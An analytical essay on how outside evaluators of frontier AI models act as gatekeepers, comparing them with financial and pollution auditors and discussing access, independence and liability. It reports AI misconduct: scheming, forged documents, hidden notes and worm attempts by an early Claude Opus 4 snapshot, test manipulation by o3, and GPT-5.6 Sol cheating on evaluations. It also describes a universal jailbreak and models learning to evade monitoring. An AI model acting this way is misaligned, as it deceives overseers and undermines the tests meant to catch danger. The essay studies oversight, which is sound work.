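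Redactions weaken this pressure but don't necessarily remove it. If they halved the effect of the warning, launching on time would still cost the developer $50 million, and it would still wait. But if the warning appeared three months after the launch, once customers had built the model into their own products, it might cost the developer only $20 million, and launching on time would be cheaper than waiting. OpenAI's right to request a delay in publication could therefore matter more than its right to redact, depending on how long a delay it can obtain.

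METR's evaluation reports have often appeared on the day of release, as they did for OpenAI's o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Customers therefore could not learn of METR's findings before they could buy the product. A launch-day report can still influence a developer that knows in advance what it will say, but in these cases OpenAI also had some control over the contents.

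The launch date can instead limit the evaluation. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reports METR's complaint that it had less time to test o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, than the earlier o1. METR had noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests to get a better score, and it warned that testing a model's abilities before release was not enough to manage the risks. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety. METR could tell readers that its testing had been rushed, but it could not insist on more time because it had no power to delay the launch.

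### What government institutes can block

Although a state can forbid things that a nonprofit cannot, Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test unreleased models with developers' permission, and their role is advisory. The European Commission is the main exception among the public bodies that evaluate frontier models, because it can restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model under the AI Act.

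The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed this limit. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British institute considered GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual cyberattack tasks. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI still offered a version to the general public, relying on safeguards that made the model refuse dangerous requests from all but vetted users.

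The institute also tested these safeguards. After six hours of work, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. OpenAI replied that it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak. But OpenAI released the model without confirmation from the institute, which could not properly test the final version.

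Shakeel Hashim concluded in the *Transformer* article that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe. This is slightly too strong, because OpenAI had also hired outside testers, though the public knew their results only through OpenAI. Hashim conceded that the new safeguards might work, and that OpenAI also monitored users and banned suspicious accounts. His complaint about the process is harder to answer. The institute had found a serious flaw and OpenAI had changed the product in response, but OpenAI did not have to wait for the institute to check the repair.

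A power to delay would have been enough here. If developers had been required to give evaluators a week to repeat a failed test, the institute could have tried to break the repaired safeguards before the public gained access. It would not have needed to decide whether GPT-5.5's benefits outweighed its risks, the kind of judgment that makes a veto over release controversial. The developer would have kept the final decision, and a week's delay would have harmed it far less than a ban.

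A week would also be less useful for dangers that take longer to test. An evaluator that suspects a model of concealing its abilities may need months, and a developer could wait out a shorter period.

### Cases in which an outside finding preceded a change

Apollo Research advised Anthropic against using an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4, a version saved partway through development, either inside or outside the company. Anthropic's system card for the model, published in May 2025, says Apollo gave this advice because the snapshot schemed and deceived so often when given a strong goal. In some tests it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

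Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version instead of that snapshot. It might have done this without Apollo's advice, because developers routinely replace early snapshots and Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its own tests. It blamed the problem mostly on the snapshot's willingness to follow harmful instructions, which it had not yet trained the model to resist. Apollo's advice may have made the repair more urgent or more thorough, but Anthropic decided what to change and judged that the final model was safe enough to release.

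GPT-5.5 is a better example of an outside finding that changed a product. The British institute discovered a jailbreak, and OpenAI says it then fixed the problem. The finding probably caused the fix, or at least brought it forward. There is no sign that the finding changed the release date.

Outside reviewers influenced how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the models it let anyone download in August 2025. People can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so OpenAI trained its own copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It asked outside experts to review this method over several weeks. OpenAI changed the method in response to some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

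OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July, saying it needed time for more safety tests. The reviewers may have contributed to that decision, but OpenAI presented it as its own. In its account of outside testing, OpenAI says it will explain how this work has shaped its deployment decisions, but it gives no example of an outside tester postponing or preventing a release.

METR has mostly reviewed documents at Anthropic. In March 2026, it published its review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR 2026). Anthropic had sent METR a revised version of the report on March 3, and METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match. The model was already on the market, so the review could improve the published argument for its safety but not affect the original decision to release it.

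METR (2026) was more critical in May, when it found that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its models, and METR's objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR also noted earlier research showing how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys. An auditor who reached a similar view of a company's accounts could refuse to sign them. METR could say it was unconvinced, but Anthropic could keep using and selling its models while it improved the argument.

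In April 2026, Anthropic was withholding its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's hacking ability, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with similar, if perhaps slightly weaker, abilities. According to Transformer, nothing would have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos too. A developer can thus impose a costly restriction on itself when no evaluator can compel it, so it is risky to credit an evaluator whenever a developer is cautious.

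### What would prove that an evaluator can block

The simplest proof that an evaluator can stop a release would be a statute that makes release unlawful without the evaluator's approval, or a contract that gives the evaluator a right to stop the release that the developer cannot cancel alone. A right to publish or employee-like access would not qualify. SE Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, but even an irrevocable right to work in Anthropic's offices would not give METR the right to stop a release.

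Without such a rule, proof that an evaluator can block a release would have to come from what happens in practice, and the Opus 4 case shows why one unreleased model is weak evidence. Suppose an early snapshot has a 95 percent chance of staying unreleased if the evaluator cannot block it, and a 100 percent chance if the evaluator can. Someone who initially saw a 10 percent chance that Apollo had blocking power should raise that estimate to only about 10.5 percent after learning that the snapshot stayed unreleased.

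An objection to a finished model would be much more informative. The developer would need to have set a launch date and completed its own safety checks before the evaluator objected. It would then have to postpone or cancel the launch despite some harm to its own interests, and records would have to show that the objection was the reason. Outsiders rarely see planned launch dates, but embedded evaluators may. They could record the date, their recommendation and the developer's decision, and publish all three once the developer had released or abandoned the model.

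A series of such records would also show whether developers postpone launches more often when evaluators object. If developers postponed 30 percent of launches without an objection and 35 percent with one, the objections would seem to matter little. A rise to 90 percent would be stronger evidence that they matter, but the evaluator might be objecting to flaws that the developer had also found and would have fixed anyway. The best evidence would come from cases in which the developer's own tests favored release, its managers still disagreed with the evaluator after hearing the objection, and the model stayed unreleased.

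## Whether developers can skip testing or change evaluators

An evaluator's objection can delay a release only if the developer has let the evaluator test the model and cannot easily do without that evaluator. If a developer bypasses evaluators altogether, anyone who reads the model's documentation can notice that it contains no outside results. A developer that replaces a strict evaluator still has results to publish, and the public may never learn that the first evaluator objected. Bypass by AI developers is therefore fairly well documented, while the best evidence on replacement comes from other industries.

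### Which developers submit to outside testing

The fullest public record is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned to slow AI development, compared nine leading developers using evidence it had collected by June 3. It read the documentation for a recent flagship model from each and sent the companies a survey. For four of the nine models, it could name outsiders who ran tests before release:

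| Developer and model | Outside testers before release |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | The British institute |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | The British and American institutes, Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, Gray Swan, FAR.AI |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Irregular, SecureBio, Scale AI, Handshake AI, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design |
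| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named in the system card |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None, according to the company |
| DeepSeek, V4 | No public mention |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | No public mention |
| Mistral, Large 3 | No public mention |

All three Chinese developers, the only European one and one of the five American-owned ones have no named outside tester. For most of them, this doesn't prove that nobody tested the model. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not answer the survey, so the institute had to rely on what they had published.

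Z.ai answered the 2025 survey and said it had commissioned no outside tests. A year earlier, under its former name, Zhipu AI, it had told the Future of Life Institute that it intended to share its model with independent organizations but preferred not to name them. Customers could not have checked that answer or been much reassured by it. xAI also responded in 2025 and said it had commissioned no outside tests of the model in question.

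Chinese law requires a government security assessment of many kinds of chatbot before companies offer them to the public. The assessment mostly covers forbidden content and gives private evaluators no role.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral let anyone download the models in the table. A missing test is more serious for these models because a developer cannot recall downloaded copies if someone later finds a danger. Evaluators can also test the models without permission, as METR has done with DeepSeek's. They can then publish whatever they like, but too late to delay the release.

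Some developers still skip tests, or at least don't disclose them, despite public promises. Mistral and xAI both signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice in 2025. One of the Code's exceptions to independent testing may have covered Mistral's Large 3 or xAI's Grok 4.1. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company used an exception, tested in private or ignored its promise.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the four developers with named testers, are also the four that took part in METR's joint exercise in early 2026. METR let each developer leave without public notice at any point before that developer approved the use of its private information. If a fifth company had joined and then left because it disliked METR's findings, readers would not know. METR says it offered a silent exit partly because its work depends on good relations with developers. It also avoided comparing the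 companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main conclusions.

METR tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. The first report named the participants, so readers would notice if a company dropped out, even if METR could not say why.

The White House Accord may soon give xAI an outside assessor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported on December 6 that the Accord's six companies, including SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. If SpaceX's auditor examines xAI's work, five of the nine developers in the index will have an outside assessor of some kind, though the auditor will examine the company's controls, not each new model. The Accord says it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time" (Rugaber,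 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### Skipping part of the testing

A developer can also invite evaluators to test for some dangers but not others. For Claude Opus 4.7, the index lists only the British institute as an outside evaluator, which tested the model's hacking ability and looked for signs of misalignment. Anthropic assessed biological weapons risks itself, with no outside evaluator listed. It may have thought Opus 4.7 needed less outside testing because it considered the model less capable than its Mythos Preview model. Still, Anthropic had the fewest named testers of the four developers despite having the highest overall grade in the index, and one of the institute's reviewers complained of its "minimal external footprint".

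Developers can also avoid some scrutiny by using a model internally before outside testing is complete. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders finished testing GPT-5.5 only after many teams within the company had begun to use it. Meta said that its outside tests came before broad internal use. If a model's main danger is that it could sabotage its developer's research, OpenAI's sequence leaves the most important period, early internal use, without a completed outside check.

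None of the nine developers reported hiring independent experts to verify its tests for dangerous abilities, which would be the closest equivalent to a financial audit. An evaluator that only adds a few tests of its own leaves most of the evidence unchecked.

### How many evaluators can do the work

The table names 12 private organizations and two government institutes, but they aren't interchangeable because each has its specialty. SecureBio works on biological risks and Irregular on cyberattacks, while Gray Swan and FAR.AI looked for ways around GPT-5.5's safeguards. Apollo is the only private organization that the index links by name to tests for deception, and it worked on three of the four models. A developer that stopped working with Apollo would have trouble finding another private group with the same experience.

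Evaluators are also short of staff. METR decided not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked the capacity and partly because it was already working with OpenAI on a longer assessment. OpenAI still gave METR early access, had others test the model, and released it. This shows that a developer can release a model without a direct evaluation by the best-known evaluator and attract little attention, though OpenAI did not overrule METR, which had raised no objection.

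Counting organizations overstates how many can carry out a test from start to finish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of government AI institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labeling data to designing test tasks, but the published records don't show it running a model. The paper distinguishes authority over a test's design from authority over what the test needs, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. Developers control access, so even an evaluator with its own methods and money may be unable to repeat a test on the next model.

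A developer might also try to buy a scarce evaluator. OpenAI chose Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even if Goodfire did refuse, investors in a for-profit evaluator may accept a later offer, whereas a nonprofit like METR has no shares to sell.

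Scarcity should make an evaluator harder to replace, but this gives it more influence only if replacing it is the developer's cheapest alternative to meeting its demands. Suppose an evaluator will not endorse a model until the developer makes repairs that cost $40 million. Finding and briefing another evaluator would take a month and a half and cost $45 million in lost sales, at $30 million a month. Releasing the model with no outside evaluation would cost the developer $10 million in lost business. The developer would therefore skip the evaluation, and would do so even if finding a replacement took a year. If the law required an outside evaluation, the developer would make the repairs, since they cost $5 million less than switching evaluators.

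The scarcity of evaluators therefore helps them only where developers need one, meaning where *v* in the earlier model is above zero. Elsewhere, scarcity can even give developers an excuse not to use an evaluator, because the Code of Practice makes an exception for those that find no qualified one.

### Replacing an evaluator with staff or a friendlier firm

A developer that only wants results to show others doesn't need an equally good evaluator, because its own staff can produce a long and technically impressive report. They know the model better than any outsider, and all four developers with named testers rely mainly on internal tests to judge whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. A customer who reads a 200-page report may not care that outsiders wrote only five of the pages.

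A developer can instead choose a firm with more reason to please it. Meta listed Scale AI as an outside tester of how well Muse Spark resisted harmful requests, although Meta had bought a 49 percent stake in Scale AI in 2025. The test may have been sound, but few people would accept an auditor nearly half-owned by its client.

Most of the other testers have weaker ties to developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results. When the Future of Life Institute asked which assessors had no financial ties to the company, OpenAI listed the two government institutes and METR. The list includes none of the private organizations that tested GPT-5.5, presumably because they all accept payment. Google also pays its testers and says it checks their independence beforehand.

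An evaluator paid by a developer can lose future fees by being strict, whatever its contract says about results, because the developer decides whom to hire for the next model. No public record shows that a frontier developer has dropped an evaluator for this reason, but such a record would be hard to obtain because both may prefer to keep quiet and a contract may require them to. Industries where outside checks are older and more common offer better evidence.

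### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to submit a yearly report from an outside environmental auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The researchers randomly selected 233 of the 473 plants in the experiment for a new system.

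Under the new system, each plant received an auditor at random, and the auditor's fixed fee came from a central pool instead of from the plant. Separate teams measured the pollution again at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with those of the second team. The other 240 plants continued to choose and pay their auditors.

Auditors under the old system reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (mostly dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Plants in the new system then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical difference between plants. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest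 risk from the regulator.

Because the researchers assigned plants to the two systems at random, the new system is unlikely to have had cleaner plants, or plants with less to hide, by chance. The experiment is strong evidence that an outside check can be almost worthless when the client picks and pays the checker, and that changing the terms can fix much of the problem. It does not show how much each change contributed. Assigning auditors at random may have achieved little without the second visits, since an auditor who expects no one to check can save effort by inventing a number for any plant.

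The second visits are the hardest part to copy for AI. A second team can rerun a set of hacking tasks and compare the scores, but nobody can measure the true probability that a model will help cause a catastrophe, so nobody can reward an evaluator for estimating it correctly. The experiment also didn't test what happens when firms can skip the audit. Gujarat's plants had to submit one, and the regulator could close a plant that polluted too much, while most AI developers can refuse to be tested.

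### Shopping for a favorable opinion

Accountants use the term "opinion shopping" for a company's search for an auditor who will approve its accounts. A simple test for it is whether companies that changed auditors after an unfavorable report got a better one next. Early studies found that they often did not, which suggested that shopping did not work.

Lennox (2000), in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?*, argued that the outcomes of companies that change auditors should be compared with what would have happened had they stayed, rather than with the outcomes of companies that did stay. Suppose 20 companies change auditors after a warning, and 12 of them (60 percent) receive another warning the next year. If 60 percent of the companies that kept their auditors also receive another warning, changing seems to have made no difference. But the 20 that changed may have been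 in worse financial shape. If 16 of them would have received a second warning from their old auditors, changing auditors helped four companies avoid a second warning.

Lennox used data on British listed companies to estimate the report each would have received if it had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. He concluded that companies successfully shopped for favorable reports, since they tended to keep or change auditors according to which choice made an unfavorable report less likely. Some therefore avoided a bad report by staying with a lenient auditor, which a count of auditor changes would not reveal. The method's weakness is that its conclusion depends on how accurately a statistical model predicts reports that nobody ever observes.

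Researchers could not repeat this study for frontier AI today because there are too few developers and evaluators, and evaluators don't issue a standard opinion that could be counted as favorable or unfavorable. But the study's warning still applies to AI. A developer that has worked with the same evaluator for years may have had no reason to leave, so a stable relationship doesn't prove that the evaluator is strict.

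A larger study, of vehicle emissions testing, shows how competition can encourage leniency. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed about 28 million tests at more than 11,000 inspection stations in New York State. Stations with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to pass cars that should have failed.

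This finding complicates the case for training more AI evaluators. A larger supply would ease the staff shortage and reduce dependence on a few groups like Apollo, but it would also make it easier for a developer unhappy with one evaluator to switch to another. This should be less of a problem in frontier testing than in car inspection, because AI evaluators usually publish some of their work and experts can criticize it, while only customers can see that an inspection station is lenient. METR and the government institutes also have no fees to lose, though private firms that accept payment are closer to the position of inspection stations.

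### A compulsory audit that employers could skip

New York City's Local Law 144 shows that companies can continue to bypass audits after a legislature makes them compulsory. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish a summary of their yearly bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or about 5 percent, and notices from 13.

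The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its software does so. An employer with no audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell which explanation is correct. The same problem arises with Mistral and the exceptions to the Code of Practice.

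The published audits also had suspiciously good results, with nearly all the impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often, and American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Hiring tools may be fairer than their critics suppose. But employers with bad results could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law did not apply to them, in which case the public would have seen only the good audits.

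A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), suggests that many employers were breaking the rules. The city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. Job applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so they are unlikely to complain about a missing audit.

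Frontier developers would find it harder to escape notice in this way. There are perhaps a dozen of them, their releases make the news, and a law can identify them by revenue or computing power instead of asking them to judge whether they are covered. New York's experience is more relevant to narrower choices that a law might leave to the developer, such as whether an updated model counts as new or is similar enough to an earlier one to need no test. A developer under pressure to launch would have the same reason as New York's employers to decide in its own favor. But a first violation of Local Law 144 costs at most $500, so the employers' behavior is weak evidence of how developers would respond to penalties in the millions.

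### Rules that make switching harder

The most direct remedy is to take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Gujarat's regulator began assigning auditors randomly in 2015, after the experiment. For AI, a public body could assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on large developers. A levy of $10 million on each of the four developers that already invite outside evaluators would be small for those companies and would raise $40 million, almost five times what METR spent in 2024.

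Finance offers a less encouraging precedent. After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study a system in which a board would assign a credit rating agency to each new structured security (an investment built from many loans). This would stop issuers from picking the most generous agency. The Commission did the study but never set up the board.

Random assignment also requires more than one evaluator who can do the same job. A public body could choose among several organizations for tests of hacking ability, but for deception it might have to assign Apollo every time. Apollo could not then lose the work by being strict, but it would also face little competition if its tests became careless. The public body would therefore need someone else to check Apollo's results, as the second teams did in Gujarat.

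Rotation has the same difficulty, because another qualified gatekeeper must be available to take over. Some rules force a company to change its gatekeeper after a fixed period, so that neither becomes too dependent on the other. Langenbucher mentions that the EU has required this of credit rating agencies in certain cases. A compulsory change removes the threat of dismissal, because the gatekeeper knows it will lose the client anyway.

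American securities law is milder. A listed company may change its auditor, but it must file a public notice within four business days. The notice must state whether the auditor resigned or the company dismissed it, whether the auditor's reports in the past two years contained an adverse or qualified opinion, and whether the two had any serious disagreement over the accounts or the scope of the audit, including any they later settled.

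The departing auditor then writes a letter saying whether it agrees with the company's account, and the company must file the letter too. To discourage shopping, the rule also requires the company to disclose whether it asked the new auditor beforehand how it would treat a disputed item or what opinion it might give. Under American auditing standards, the new auditor must also try to ask the old one about disagreements and the reasons for the change. The client can forbid the old auditor to answer, but the new one should treat a refusal as a warning.

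A similar rule for AI could require a developer to announce that an evaluator had stopped work, say who ended the arrangement, and describe any dispute over access, the scope of the tests or the safety of the model. It would have to override confidentiality clauses like those in OpenAI's testing contracts. Accounting rules treat a disagreement as serious if the auditor would have mentioned it in its report had the company not resolved it. AI evaluators have no standard report, so the rule would need its own definition, which might cover any case in which the evaluator advised against a release or said it could not reach a conclusion with the access it had.

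Disclosure of this kind could discourage developers from working with evaluators while testing remains voluntary. METR let companies leave without any public notice because it wanted them to join, and some might have stayed away if they had been required to explain publicly why they left. Only developers that had worked with evaluators would have anything to disclose, and those that had worked with several would have to explain each departure. The American rule avoids this problem because listed companies must have an auditor.

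Evaluators could adopt one part of the system without waiting for a law. They could all agree to refuse a developer's invitation until the developer had named every evaluator that previously examined the model and allowed those evaluators to speak freely. Such an agreement would be easy to organize because the field has only about a dozen private organizations, though a joint refusal to deal with a customer might raise questions under competition law. The agreement would also fail if a single firm stayed out and accepted the developers that the others had turned away.

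## Whether evaluators can detect the danger at a reasonable cost

Kraakman's last condition is that legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. Even an evaluator that developers could neither bypass nor replace would be a poor gatekeeper if it could not find the danger. Auditors know fairly well what misconduct looks like in a set of accounts, and they can demand the records that would reveal it. AI evaluators, by contrast, have no agreed definition of a dangerous model and often see only a small part of what they are judging.

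### What an evaluator would be liable for missing

Suppose a company records a $10 million sale that never took place. The entry is false on the day the company makes it, and an auditor could discover this by contacting the supposed customer or looking for the payment. If the auditor does neither, a court can compare its work with normal audit practice.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model has a one percent chance of contributing to a catastrophe in its first year, and a catastrophe follows. The forecast may still have been right. An evaluator that correctly gave this forecast for 100 models would have a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. But a careless evaluator might give the same forecast for a model whose true risk was ten percent. After a single disaster, a court could tell the two evaluators apart only by examining how each had reached its forecast, and it would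 need a standard for judging those methods.

Langenbucher doubts that AI gatekeepers have an agreed benchmark for what counts as an error. An auditor and its client both know the accounting rules well, she writes, whereas an AI gatekeeper must first build a common understanding with its client, often between lawyers used to vague terms and engineers used to precise ones. She expects benchmarks for contested concepts like fairness to emerge after the fact, if at all, so a gatekeeper may learn that something counts as an error only after making it. Her examples come mostly from fields like hiring and lending, where a regulator can at least count how many people in each group got the job or the loan, but there is no such count for catastrophes that have not happened yet.

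She also cites the American judge Benjamin Cardozo, who warned in 1931 against exposing auditors to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Cardozo was thinking of people who lend money relying on bad accounts. His warning fits frontier models better, since they could injure people anywhere in the world who have never heard of the evaluator.

A law could avoid part of the problem by making evaluators liable for false or incomplete reports of their testing instead of for wrong forecasts. A court can establish whether an evaluator ran the tests it reported, used the version of the model it named and disclosed the results that contradicted its conclusion. This would catch an evaluator that invented its results, as many of the pollution auditors in Gujarat seem to have done, but not an honest evaluator whose tests were too weak to find the danger.

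### How much evaluators can see

The strength of a test depends heavily on access. The EU's Code of Practice requires the developers that sign it to give evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say in detail what that means. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, each of which includes the access below it:

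| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it requests, read its written-out reasoning, test earlier versions and switch off safety filters | Sensitive topics in the training data, the model's tools, a summary of internal tests, details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Retrain it on the evaluator's own data and see how likely it was to choose each word | How the developer carried out its own tests | At least 20 business days |
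| AL3 | Inspect and alter the calculations inside it | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

They match AL1 to what the Code calls best practice, AL2 to the state of the art, and AL3 to methods that go beyond it. They acknowledge that the Code can be read in other ways.

Deeper access mainly reduces false negatives, which are dangers that a test misses. Suppose a model gives working instructions for a weapon once in every 10,000 requests. An evaluator that can only send requests has about a 10 percent chance of seeing the instructions at least once in 1,000 requests, while a million requests from users would produce them about 100 times. With AL2 access, the evaluator could calculate how likely the model was to give a particular dangerous answer without waiting for it to appear. It could also retrain the model to stop refusing,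 and so learn whether the refusals were hiding dangerous knowledge.

Deeper access also creates more risk and work for the developer. A dishonest or careless evaluator could use the model's word probabilities to work out its size and design, and the developer's staff have to supervise the evaluation. Charnock and colleagues think that remote connections, confidentiality agreements and other ordinary safeguards make AL2 achievable now. They are more cautious about AL3, which no outside evaluator had tried on a closed frontier model by January 2026. Their levels are based on public information about access, so developers may have given some evaluators more access than Charnock and colleagues knew.

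Delay may be the most expensive part of an evaluation. If testing delays a launch by 20 business days, a developer that would earn $30 million a month from the new model loses about $30 million, more than most evaluators spend in a year. Developers can avoid some of this loss by preparing the launch during the evaluation, but the model may then change before release, and the results may no longer apply.

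In practice, evaluators have often had much less time. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, which fell short of even AL1 on this measure. In Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, recalls that evaluators used to have about five weeks. A court applying a negligence rule would have to decide how much an evaluator could reasonably find under a one-week deadline it did not set.

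### How much an audit can promise

In another proposal from January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four "AI Assurance Levels" based on how much confidence an audit can justify. At AAL-1, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the developer tells it and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, takes less on trust and examines risks across the company. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

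An auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organizationally feasible yet. Several of them work for METR, Apollo and other organizations that could sell or perform such audits, so they have an interest in a larger role for auditors. Their admission that auditors can promise so little is more credible for that reason.

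This limit matters because gatekeeper liability is meant mainly for cases where clients hide something. Aurora Foods' auditors missed a second set of books, but they at least had a right to ask for the first set. An AI evaluator at AAL-1 may not know which internal records exist. If so, holding the evaluator liable for missing a developer's deception would punish it for something it could not have prevented.

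Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as the developer changes the model or the software around it, and they want each finding to lapse automatically once its main assumptions no longer hold. This would be a sensible limit on liability too, because an evaluator should not be liable for a version it never evaluated. They also propose a legal safe harbor for auditors that follow established best practices. That would first require such practices to be established, and they call the standards for developers' work with outside assessors "nascent".

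### METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can go wrong even with fairly good access. OpenAI gave METR online access to the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to running the model with Codex, its software for coding agents, and updated its answers to questions from METR's joint exercise earlier in the year. On the scale proposed by Charnock and colleagues, access to the model itself was close to AL1.

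METR's usual measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

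| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can make a model look too weak, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding such attempts left METR without any data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, so the second interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

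METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, the company under evaluation. The conclusion was reasonable, but if those scores had been misleading, METR could have passed the error on without being careless, as TÜV Rheinland did when it relied on a fraudulent manufacturer's documents.

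METR was somewhat reassured that the model cheated and concealed misbehavior in fairly obvious ways, and that OpenAI noticed and reported incidents from its internal use. METR reasoned that the same monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. This is plausible for a model that hides its intentions badly. But METR accepted that it would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It also accepted that ordinary testing before release cannot settle the matter. A court would then have trouble using a model's behavior in tests as evidence, since frequent cheating is a bad sign but an absence of cheating may mean the model has learned to hide it.

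OpenAI had to approve the text of METR's evaluation. METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions or tone. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. If the law had made METR liable for failing to prevent a dangerous release, METR could have found a danger, lacked permission to publish it and still been sued.

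Apollo tested the same model for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. Such a comparison is easier to make than an absolute judgment, but it provides little reassurance if the earlier models were more dangerous than anyone realized.

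### The price of a realistic test

Harder tests could produce firmer results, but some are expensive. To test whether a model can exploit serious unpublished software flaws, an evaluator needs some of those flaws. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Canal says that testing this responsibly would mean buying such flaws on the market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. A set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, or roughly 12 to 24 percent of METR's 2024 spending. The evaluator would also have to replace each flaw once the software's maker fixed and publicly described it, because later models could learn about it in training.

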